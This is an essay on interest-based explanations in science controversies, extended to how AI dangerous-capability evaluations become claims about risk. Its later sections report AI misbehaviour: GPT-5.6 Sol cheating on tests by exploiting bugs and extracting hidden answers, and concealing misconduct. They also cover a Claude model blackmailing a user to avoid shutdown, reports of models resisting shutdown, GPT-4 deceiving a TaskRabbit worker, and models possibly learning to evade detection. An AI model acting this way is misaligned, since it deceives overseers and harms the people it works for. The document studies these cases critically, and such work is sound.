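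Michel Callon and John Law raised a different problem in *On Interests and Their Transformation* (1982). They argued that people work out their interests during a dispute, partly because others try to persuade them, so those interests cannot be fixed causes of the dispute. Callon's *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986) gives an example. Three marine researchers wanted to restock the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in France, and they told the local fishermen that a successful experiment would serve their long-term interests. The fishermen's representatives agreed, but some of the fishermen later raided the experimental scallops. An analyst who began by defining "the fishermen's interest" would have had to choose between the interest the representatives accepted and the one the raiders acted on. Callon adds that sociologists disagree about classes and interests at least as much as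 scientists disagree about nature, which makes such concepts a shaky basis for explaining science.

Barnes had already accepted part of this in *Scientific Knowledge and Sociological Theory* (1974), where he wrote that no logical relationship ties an idea to a purpose, and that a belief which works in one situation may be useless in another. On his view, an interest explanation applies to particular people at a particular time, so it can allow for interests that change. MacKenzie became sympathetic to Callon's approach. In the interview *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (Schyfter and MacKenzie, 2018), he says that it prompts interesting and productive questions, even if he would not always answer them the same way.

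Callon and Law are right that in many cases interests form during a dispute. Partway through the ozone dispute, for example, DuPont came to see regulation as profitable. But such an interest can still explain what happens afterwards. The historian has to establish when it formed rather than assume it was there from the beginning.

### Four accounts of fluoridation

Explaining people's beliefs by their interests is only one way to study a public controversy. Martin and Richards describe four approaches and apply each to fluoridation, which means adding fluoride to public water supplies to prevent tooth decay. The US Public Health Service and the American Dental Association have backed fluoridation since the early 1950s. Many local citizens' groups have opposed it, with support from a minority of scientists and dentists.

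| Approach | Account of fluoridation | Why disputes end |
|---|---|---|
| Positivist | Science has shown that fluoridation works and is safe, so the analyst asks why some people still oppose it. | The evidence settles the scientific question, though outside pressures can keep the public dispute alive. |
| Group politics | Supporters used their authority and local connections. Opponents rallied people with claims of harm and objections to compulsory medication. | One side has more money, status or supporters. |
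| Constructivist | Supporters held key posts in dental journals and professional bodies, and could dismiss criticism of the trials behind fluoridation. | One side persuades or outmanoeuvres the other among scientists. |
| Social structural | Leading dentists favoured a measure that did not threaten the sugary food industry, and then used the profession's power against critics. | The dominant institutions prevail. |

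Some of these accounts answer different questions, so they could all be correct. A positivist asks why opposition continued after most experts had made up their minds, while a structural analyst asks why dentists promoted fluoride rather than campaigning against sugar.

The positivist and constructivist accounts conflict over why supporters of fluoridation rejected criticism of the trials, which compared children's teeth in cities with and without fluoride. The criticism may have been weak, or the critics may have lacked power. Deciding between these explanations requires assessing the criticism. A positivist leaves that to mainstream scientists, and a strict constructivist declines to do it, so neither approach can settle the question alone.

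Martin and Richards recommend combining approaches so that an analyst can examine the trials, the campaigning groups and the dental profession's power together. They report that the profession blocked research funds, refused publication and deregistered dentists who opposed fluoridation. These actions help explain why few dentists spoke against it, whichever side was right about the science. But Martin and Richards also use the profession's power to explain why its judgements prevailed despite being "problematic". Calling the judgements problematic is an assessment of the science, which a strictly symmetrical analyst would not make.

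### Whether symmetry helps the weaker side

Pam Scott, Richards and Martin argued in *Captives of Controversy* (1990) that a symmetrical analysis tends to help the side with less scientific authority. Richards's research on vitamin C illustrates the argument. The chemist Linus Pauling claimed that very large doses could control cancer, but two trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit, and most doctors considered the matter settled. A symmetrical analyst points out that the Mayo researchers designed their trials around their own ideas of how a cancer drug should work, which Pauling did not share. Both sides then appear to have social reasons for their beliefs. This weakens the Mayo Clinic's position more than Pauling's, because the clinic's authority rested on the claim that it had simply tested the treatment.

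The argument is convincing as applied to readers who trusted the orthodox side because they thought it free of social influence. It does not show that the analysis is biased, since an accurate description can help one side. But if the orthodox side is right, an analyst who describes only the social causes of belief will leave readers further from the truth. Disputants will also try to recruit any analyst who seems useful to them. Scott and her colleagues concluded that neutrality is a myth in such cases.

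Analysts can also gradually come to side with the powerful. MacKenzie, a longstanding member of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, interviewed nuclear weapons designers, some of whom took a risk by speaking to him. He told Schyfter that it would have been wrong to accept their hospitality and then denounce them.

In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), the French sociologist Bruno Latour worried that people who deny well-established findings were using arguments very like his own. He had spent much of his career showing how much work goes into establishing a scientific fact. Then he read that a Republican strategist was advising politicians to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. *STS as a Program of Ontological Disobedience* (Mikami and Woolgar, 2018) later discussed whether science and technology studies (STS) had become a luxury that society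 could no longer justify.

The resemblance Latour noticed between denial and STS is real, but he did not show that anyone had learned denial from STS, and the tobacco companies had organised their campaign more than twenty years before Bloor's book. That scientists have interests too is a good reason to study both sides, but it doesn't justify ignoring what one of them found. Latour proposed that critics get closer to facts by describing everything that supports them, rather than merely exposing their human origins.

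### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Explaining why someone holds a belief does not show that the belief is false. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*, and so is accepting one merely because its source is admirable. Collier's *In Defence of Epistemology* makes this point against Marxists who dismissed ideas as bourgeois, since some of what the bourgeoisie believed might be true.

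The origin of a claim can still affect how much it counts as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a chemical has a 0.30 probability of being harmful. Its maker would call it safe with a probability of 0.95 if it were safe and 0.90 if it were harmful. When the maker calls it safe, the reader's probability of harm should fall only to about 0.29 under Bayes' rule, so the reader is right to give the statement almost no weight. But raising the probability of harm because the maker denied it would commit the genetic fallacy, unless the maker was more likely to deny harm when the chemical was harmful than when it was safe.

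Yule refuted Pearson's figure for eye colour by recalculating it, and his argument would have been just as sound if Pearson had opposed eugenics. Pearson's motives, whatever they were, also have no bearing on which measure suits a particular table. Statisticians still use his coefficient where a continuous quantity plausibly lies behind the categories, as in some psychological tests, and medical researchers routinely use the odds ratio, on which Yule's Q is based.

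### Five tests for attributing a reading to a stake

Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, treats a causal explanation as an answer to a contrastive question about why one thing happened rather than another. This clears up much confusion about stakes. For example, why DuPont changed its position in 1986 is a separate question from why it moved before its competitors, and an analyst who asks only "was it the science or the money?" will miss the difference. Once the contrast is clear, five tests help to establish whether a stake explains a reading.

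A stake must precede the belief it is meant to explain. Pearson's support for eugenics meets this condition, because it was well established by the time he and Yule quarrelled in print. Christopher Portier's payments from lawyers suing Monsanto do not, because they came after IARC's conclusion on glyphosate. An expected reward can influence people before they receive it, but the analyst needs evidence that they expected it.

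The evidence that a stake explains a belief is stronger when a party's reading changed with its stake while the scientific evidence stayed the same. The experiments with the motorcyclist's lawsuit are the clearest example. In historical cases, a change in stake can seldom be separated so neatly from a change in the scientific evidence. Pearson never gave up eugenics, so nobody can observe whether he would then have changed his mind about the coefficient.

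A historian can instead compare parties that had the same evidence but different stakes. Yule is a useful comparison for Pearson because they had so much else in common. But one pair proves little, since the two also differed in temperament and in the problems they worked on. The comparison is more convincing if many people with one stake favour a reading and many with the other reject it. The historian also has to include people whose readings do not suit their stakes, since leaving them out would be selecting evidence much as a propagandist does.

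Private records can show whether a party believed what it said in public. If the records contradict its public statements, as the tobacco companies' did, the party's stake probably explains what it said, but does not explain what it believed, because its private reading of the evidence went against that stake. If the two match, the party was probably sincere, though it may still have been biased.

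Finally, the analyst should say what would count against the explanation. Evidence that many committed eugenicists preferred Q, or that statisticians with no interest in heredity generally insisted on the normal coefficient, would count against MacKenzie's account of Pearson. His treatment of William Bateson, a Cambridge biologist who opposed Pearson on heredity, is harder to test. MacKenzie traced Bateson's outlook to his attachment to traditional Cambridge, and wrote that Bateson defended it despite a largely unsuccessful career there. Edwards shows that the university valued Bateson highly and made him a professor. This correction does not weaken the explanation, because a successful man has even more reason to defend his university. But if the explanation fits equally well whether Bateson succeeded or failed, his career does not support it.

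Although R. A. Fisher was as committed to eugenics as Pearson was, MacKenzie concluded that eugenics does not, in general, explain what was new in Fisher's statistical theory. This makes his account of Pearson somewhat more credible, because it shows he was willing to report that he had looked for an influence and not found one.

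## How an AI evaluation result becomes a claim about danger

Regulators of dieldrin had to draw conclusions about people from tumours in mice. AI developers face a similar problem when they ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, because they cannot run the real attack as an experiment. They rely on *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether an AI system can do, or help people do, something seriously harmful. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run these tests before releasing a new model and publish some of the results.

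### From a threat to a release decision

A developer takes roughly seven steps to get from a worry about misuse to a decision about release. Each one requires a judgement.

| Step | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Which attackers and harms matter enough to test for |
| Task | What can safely stand in for the harmful act |
| Elicitation | How hard to work at drawing out the model's best performance |
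| Score | What counts as success, and what counts as cheating |
| Comparison | Which people or tools to measure the model against |
| Capability threshold | How much capability calls for stronger safeguards |
| Release decision | Whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough |

The choice of scenario limits what the tests can find. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that political persuasion did not meet its criteria and moved it to other policies. Even a very high score for manipulating voters would therefore not count as a dangerous capability under this framework.

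A test of whether an AI model could help cause harm has to be safe to run, so it always measures something less than the ability to cause that harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report the company published with the model in September, describes a test in which the model predicted whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble properly. Anthropic treats a good score as an early indicator, since designing a dangerous virus would take many other skills.

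*Elicitation* means trying to draw out a model's best performance. OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. An *open-weight model* has public trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. Testers may therefore also need to train it further, as an attacker could.

Even automated scoring can be wrong. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must design DNA fragments that would get past the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders. Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work in a laboratory and fail some that would, and plans to retire the test.

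A score also needs something to compare it with. On a set of virology questions with images, experts averaged 0.22 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. The model answers such questions better than those experts, but this comparison does not measure *uplift*, which is how much an AI system improves a person's performance at a harmful task beyond what their existing tools allow. OpenAI's biology threshold measures uplift against the tools available in 2021. A model will usually look more dangerous against that baseline than against the tools an attacker could use today.

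A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but its decision about whether the model has done so also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends a decision, and senior management accepts or rejects it. Whether OpenAI releases the model then depends on the safeguards as well as the capability. It can also depend on competitors, because OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones.

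### Why a failed test shows less than a passed one

A model that breaks into a well-defended computer has shown that it can, but failing to break in doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI therefore regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do.

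Bayes' rule shows that a model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks a skill when the testing is better at revealing that skill. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a model has some dangerous skill, and that a model without it could never pass the test. A pass then raises the probability to 1. If the testing would reveal the skill 95 percent of the time when the model has it, a failure lowers the probability to about 0.05. If the testing would reveal it only half the time, a failure lowers the probability to 0.33.

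Passes are less conclusive in practice, because a model may have cheated or seen the answers in its training data. If one in ten models without the skill would pass for such reasons, a pass on the weaker test raises the probability only to 0.83. OpenAI worried about this when its Astra model got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The company then built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

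In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins described why a negative result can be hard to interpret. In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Their results counted against Weber only if their detectors worked. The obvious way to check a detector was to see whether it picked up gravitational waves, but physicists disagreed about whether any were strong enough to detect. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*.

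Collins also studied a type of laser for which the regress hardly arose, because everyone could see whether the beam burned through a target. Many hacking tests are similar, because testers can see whether an exploit runs commands on the target machine. The regress applies more to tests that a model fails, and to skills such as designing a new pathogen, where testers cannot safely try out the product.

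Physicists could get out of the circle by feeding pulses of known energy into a detector and seeing whether it registered them. The philosopher Allan Franklin argued that such checks gave them good reasons to reject Weber's claim. AI testers can do something similar by training a model to hide a known skill and checking whether their methods recover it. Collins replied that the pulses help only if they resemble the real signal, and the same limit applies to AI tests. A skill that researchers have hidden may be easier to recover than one that nobody has thought to look for.

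The regress is harder to escape when testers look for bad behaviour rather than skill. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. The disclosures gave METR some reassurance because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

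OpenAI reported a result of this kind two months later. In simulated tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI attributed this to better training. So large a difference is good evidence that something changed, but we cannot tell from the test alone whether Astra had become more obedient or better at recognising such tests. METR's position is reasonable, but anyone who would worry about both results needs to say what further evidence would be reassuring. METR suggests that such evidence would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

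### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people AI and others none, then see who does better. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off.

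The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the other group. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The tasks proved much harder, which by the researchers' calculation left the trial with only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

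Other measures favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of its members completed the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that combined evidence from all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the AI group had done slightly worse on them.

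This change of direction is legitimate in principle. A handful of successes is weak evidence about the core tasks, so the statistical model gives more weight to the pattern across the other tasks. But this assumes that AI helps with different tasks in broadly similar ways, and the transcripts give some reason to doubt that. The AI models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes when participants had to choose DNA fragments. The researchers also chose this analysis after the fact, though several alternative statistical models gave similar overall estimates.

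If 6.6 percent of unaided novices can complete the core tasks, the interval for those tasks implies that between 4.5 and 15.5 percent could do so with AI. Someone who finds the trial reassuring can point out that most novices would fail even at the top of this range. Someone worried about misuse can reply that the top of the range is more than double the unaided rate, which would matter a great deal if thousands of people tried. Both accept the same result but disagree about how much added risk would justify action.

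The trial also became dated quickly because developers released stronger models before the eight weeks were over, whereas dieldrin stayed the same while scientists argued about it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They suggest that participants with more practice might have got better help from the same models, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

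### Whether the test resembles use

The models in the trial had done very well on written biology tests, and some had outscored experts. Novices in a laboratory gained much less from them than a tester might have expected from those scores alone, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) describes a similar argument about nuclear missiles. The US Air Force tested the accuracy of its missiles by firing them west from California to Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics, including some who preferred bombers, argued that a missile that was accurate on the test route could miss on one it had never flown, for instance because of differences in the earth's gravity. Defenders replied that they had measured gravity well enough to correct for this.

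Nobody could check the test results by firing missiles at Soviet cities. MacKenzie argued that a test result applies to real use only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and people have to judge which ways those are. A critic can always find some difference, so pointing one out is a weak objection. It becomes a strong one if there is reason to think the difference would change the result.

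Participants in Hong's trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made the work easier for them than for an attacker. They could also work only four hours a day for eight weeks, whereas an attacker could work longer. These differences affect both groups in the trial, so it is hard to tell whether uplift outside it would be larger or smaller.

The objection also applies to the model under test. Most of the people who probed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for help with weapons used an earlier version, because the finished model might have refused. Anthropic suspects that the earlier version had worse scientific judgement than the finished one. The model's poor judgement was one of Anthropic's main reasons for concluding that it was not capable enough to cross a higher threshold, so the company says it is modestly less confident in that conclusion.

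Collins's and MacKenzie's arguments apply to different parts of the inference. Collins's experimenters' regress is about whether the test worked, and it matters most when a model fails. MacKenzie's question about missiles arises even when the test worked perfectly and the model passed, because the model may not be able to do in an attack what it did in the test.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

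METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that task length is how long a skilled person would take, not how long the model runs. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the instructions ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

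METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The interval's upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The model's ranking also depends on which row is used. At 11.3 hours, it is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

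How to score cheating depends on what the result will be used to judge. Someone who wants to know whether the model does honest work should count cheating as failure, though this probably understates the model's skill, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed without one. Someone worried about hacking might count at least some cheating as success, because getting at hidden files takes skill and an attacker does not care about the rules. But doing so probably overstates how well the model would do on long research projects, since most real problems have no hidden answer to copy.

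METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, and that its software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based these conclusions on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The conclusion may well be correct, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it. An argument from the trend is also least reliable where the stakes are highest, because testers most need to notice a model that has jumped well ahead of the trend. Physicists were in a similar position when Weber reported waves far stronger than they expected from theory, and they took the surprising result as a reason to doubt his detector. METR had better grounds for doubt than surprise alone, since it could describe how the model had cheated.

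### "Not ruled out" and "not shown"

When tests leave a capability uncertain, the wording of the threshold can determine whether a developer applies safeguards. Suppose the evidence gives a 30 percent chance that a model could help with an attack. A developer that requires safeguards unless it is 95 percent sure the model lacks this capability will apply them, while one that requires safeguards only if it is 95 percent sure the model has it will not. The two would act differently at any probability between 5 and 95 percent.

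The first rule requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough, much as American law required pesticide manufacturers to show that their products were safe. The second requires someone else to show that the model is dangerous. Choosing between them is a question of inductive risk, because the better rule depends on how bad the consequences of each kind of error would be. The rules also give developers different reasons to test, since weak testing leaves a developer with safeguards it may not need under the first rule but lets it go without them under the second.

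OpenAI's statements about Astra became more definite within a month. OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, called Critical, applies if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, refers to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra did meet it.

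The first statement led OpenAI to tighten its security and pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. The statement was not a finding that Astra was dangerous, but OpenAI's framework tells staff to start on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

The evidence was much stronger by September. During the test built from recent flaws, Astra found and used two that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. The doubts about failed tests do not apply to these successes. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. It presumably expected the same skills to work elsewhere, which seems reasonable. It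 then decided that its safeguards were good enough to release the model, with tighter limits on the most advanced hacking uses.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and new weapons and has assigned the burden of proof differently for each. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

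For known weapons, Anthropic applies safeguards without waiting for proof. In 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave this sort of help, according to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025). Hong's trial, which began soon afterwards, included Opus 4. The trial would not have ruled out such help either, because its intervals were wide and Anthropic's threshold for significant help does not include a number.

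The 2026 Anthropic card expresses different levels of confidence on different pages that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. Its summary states that the model has them. A later page states that it is hard to be fully confident of this and that Anthropic has "conservatively treated" earlier, weaker models as having them. Another concludes only that the model "may cross" the threshold. These statements lead to the same safeguards, but someone who quotes just one could make the model sound either proven dangerous or only suspected of being dangerous.

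Anthropic concludes in the card that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold for new weapons, although some results point the other way. In a test of designing and predicting the behaviour of RNA sequences, the model scored higher on prediction than at least 90 percent of 57 skilled people. In a planning exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, graders could not reliably tell teams of general biologists using the model from teams that included specialists. Anthropic gave more weight to reports from experts, who found that the model rarely had original ideas, made overoptimistic plans and often missed serious mistakes until challenged.

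Those weaknesses are evidence that the model lacks the capability, so Anthropic's case rests on more than an absence of proof. But the evidence comes from few people, and they did not all agree. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it zero. Anthropic says it holds the judgement with some uncertainty, and it restricted access to advanced biology anyway, which would reduce the harm if the judgement is wrong.

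Developers can also change what a threshold means. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page on a site that tracks companies' policies, reports that CB-2 used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the current wording, the test is whether a model can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification. On its face, the new wording is more demanding, because a model could help a moderately resourced team a lot without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

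### Whether the reports support their conclusions

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), the writer Zach Stein-Perlman complained that developers often reported strong results on biology and hacking tests without explaining why these indicated that a model was safe. The explanation matters because readers cannot repeat most of the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found that reports often leave out basic details of method, do not compare the model with people, or claim that it beats the human average without saying which humans. Some developers tested only versions with safeguards in place, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

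STREAM is their proposed remedy, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it with 23 experts from governments, universities, campaign and research groups, and AI companies. Among other things, it asks whether a report:

- states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability
- describes how testers drew out the model's best performance
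- gives the uncertainty in the scores and the number of runs
- explains what evidence would have shown its conclusions to be wrong
- describes notable disagreements over what the results mean.

The first and fourth items would reveal the most about the judgements involved in turning a score into a verdict. Anthropic's card partly satisfies them. It gives a threshold for a notable score on each automated test and reports that Mythos 5.1 exceeded several of these thresholds. This did not change the conclusion about new weapons, because Anthropic considers these tests necessary but not sufficient. Expert ratings had more influence on the conclusion, but the chapter does not state what ratings would have reversed it.

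McCaslin and colleagues are clear that their checklist covers only how a test is reported, so a developer could follow it perfectly while describing a test that has little to do with real attacks. Some details must stay private because they might help an attacker. For these, they suggest that an independent body examine the material and publish a statement about it.

Independence can also be limited. Hong's trial received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The Forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its report. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any based on private information. It therefore advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

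## Who reads AI evaluation results which way

Most people who comment on AI evaluations stand to gain or lose from how others read the results, and one result can both help and hurt the same person. The table lists the main effects of an alarming reading as of late 2026. A reassuring reading mostly has the opposite effects.

| Party | How an alarming reading can help it | How an alarming reading can hurt it |
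|---|---|---|
| Developers of closed models | Advertises the model's power and supports rules that burden rivals | Delays a release and invites regulation |
| Developers of open-weight models | Shows that they have caught up with the leaders | Supports limits on publishing weights |
| Evaluation organisations and their funders | Brings attention, grants and a role in law | Costs them trust if no harm follows, and may strain their access to models |
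| Government institutes | Justifies their budgets | Embarrasses a government that wants AI investment |
| Elected officials | Supports regulation, or restrictions on a foreign competitor | Undermines a promise of growth or light regulation |
| Academic critics | Vindicates those who warned of danger | Embarrasses those who called the technology overrated |

Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that a warning about a model's hacking skills also shows customers that the model is skilled. Companies can encourage such findings by choosing what access to give evaluators and which results to feature in their reports. This publicity has little downside for companies as long as the result has no legal consequences, and when Leicht was writing, no country required a model to pass particular tests before release.

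Rules that require safeguards are harder on developers of open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can add filters or ban a user, but a developer cannot do either with a downloaded copy. A developer of closed models that argues for such rules may be right about the danger and still gain from the burden on its rivals.

Leicht notes that many evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that campaign to give evaluations a role in law. He also thinks the press treats a model that misbehaves 1 percent of the time much like one that misbehaves half the time, which rewards evaluators for finding rare but dramatic behaviour. But evaluators also depend on developers' cooperation. According to the website Globaia, when METR assessed the pace of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026, Anthropic dropped one planned check before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR said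 the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Government institutes also need cooperation from AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI also announced a research collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American industry.

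Elected officials may want to regulate AI, attract investment in it or outcompete another country, so their stakes vary with their political position. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" they all face. Acting early can lock in measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people unprotected.

When a test finds that a model does something dangerous under certain conditions, people who were already worried emphasize the behavior, while people who weren't worried emphasize the conditions. Leicht calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that can be seen as either animal.

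### Tests for scheming

*Scheming* means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Summerfield and Luettgau's team worked at AISI, whose budget depends on people taking AI risks seriously, so their criticism of scheming research went against AISI's apparent interest.

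The ape researchers recorded impressive moments, such as when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim, who might have learned only that signing a lot brought food.

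Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in research on scheming, where much of the evidence was anecdotal. In one famous story, GPT-4 tricked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, into solving a test that keeps out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

Other studies lacked a suitable comparison. Researchers told a model to achieve a goal no matter what, then gave it a conflicting instruction, such as to shut itself down. The model sometimes carried on, and they reported that it was resisting shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, for instance by telling a model to recommend one dessert but also telling it that another is better. If the model was inconsistent just as often, contradictory instructions would explain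 the behaviour just as well as a drive to survive would.

They also objected to describing models as "pretending" or as "willing" to do harm. This criticism is less convincing, because deception is hard to define without saying what the deceiver believes and is trying to achieve.

Summerfield and colleagues also suggested that researchers in the field may over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour because most of them are sincerely worried about powerful AI and a small, close community writes most of the papers. This is plausible, but the paper offers little separate evidence for it, and the objections about missing controls don't depend on it. Summerfield and colleagues added that not every criticism applied to every study, and that they wanted better evidence because they took the risks seriously.

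Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how others responded to the paper by Summerfield and colleagues. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed it showed that the tests used "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most scheming papers "skip basic scientific rigor" and "interpret cherry-picked results". Both had a stake in the matter, since the Trump administration wanted light regulation of AI and Google's Gemini was among the models that one study had described as capable of scheming. Krier's criticism is nonetheless close to the paper's. Sacks went further, because Summerfield and colleagues had not said that anyone designed the tests to get headlines.

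Sacks was partly right about one study, though. Anthropic had given models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to switch the model off. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that he had wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". His team removed the harmless options one by one, for instance by telling the model that the chief executive was on a plane and could not be reached. Lynch argued that the model could still have accepted being replaced.

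Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* reports that Sacks returned to the study in 2026 and said that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times, until blackmail was "really the only logical result". The revisions changed the scenario, and in the final version Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs. This is different from running one test 200 times and reporting a single success, which would be damning. The 96 percent rate is good evidence of what the model would do in that scenario. It is very little evidence of how often such scenarios arise, just as loading a beam until it breaks does not show how often beams break in use.

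Sacks added that nobody had seen such behaviour outside tests. After he said this, it emerged in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had attacked real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Those incidents did not involve blackmail, and experts interpreted them differently too. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American. She is more worried about people who deliberately equip capable agents to cause harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, was troubled by the routes the agents repeatedly chose.

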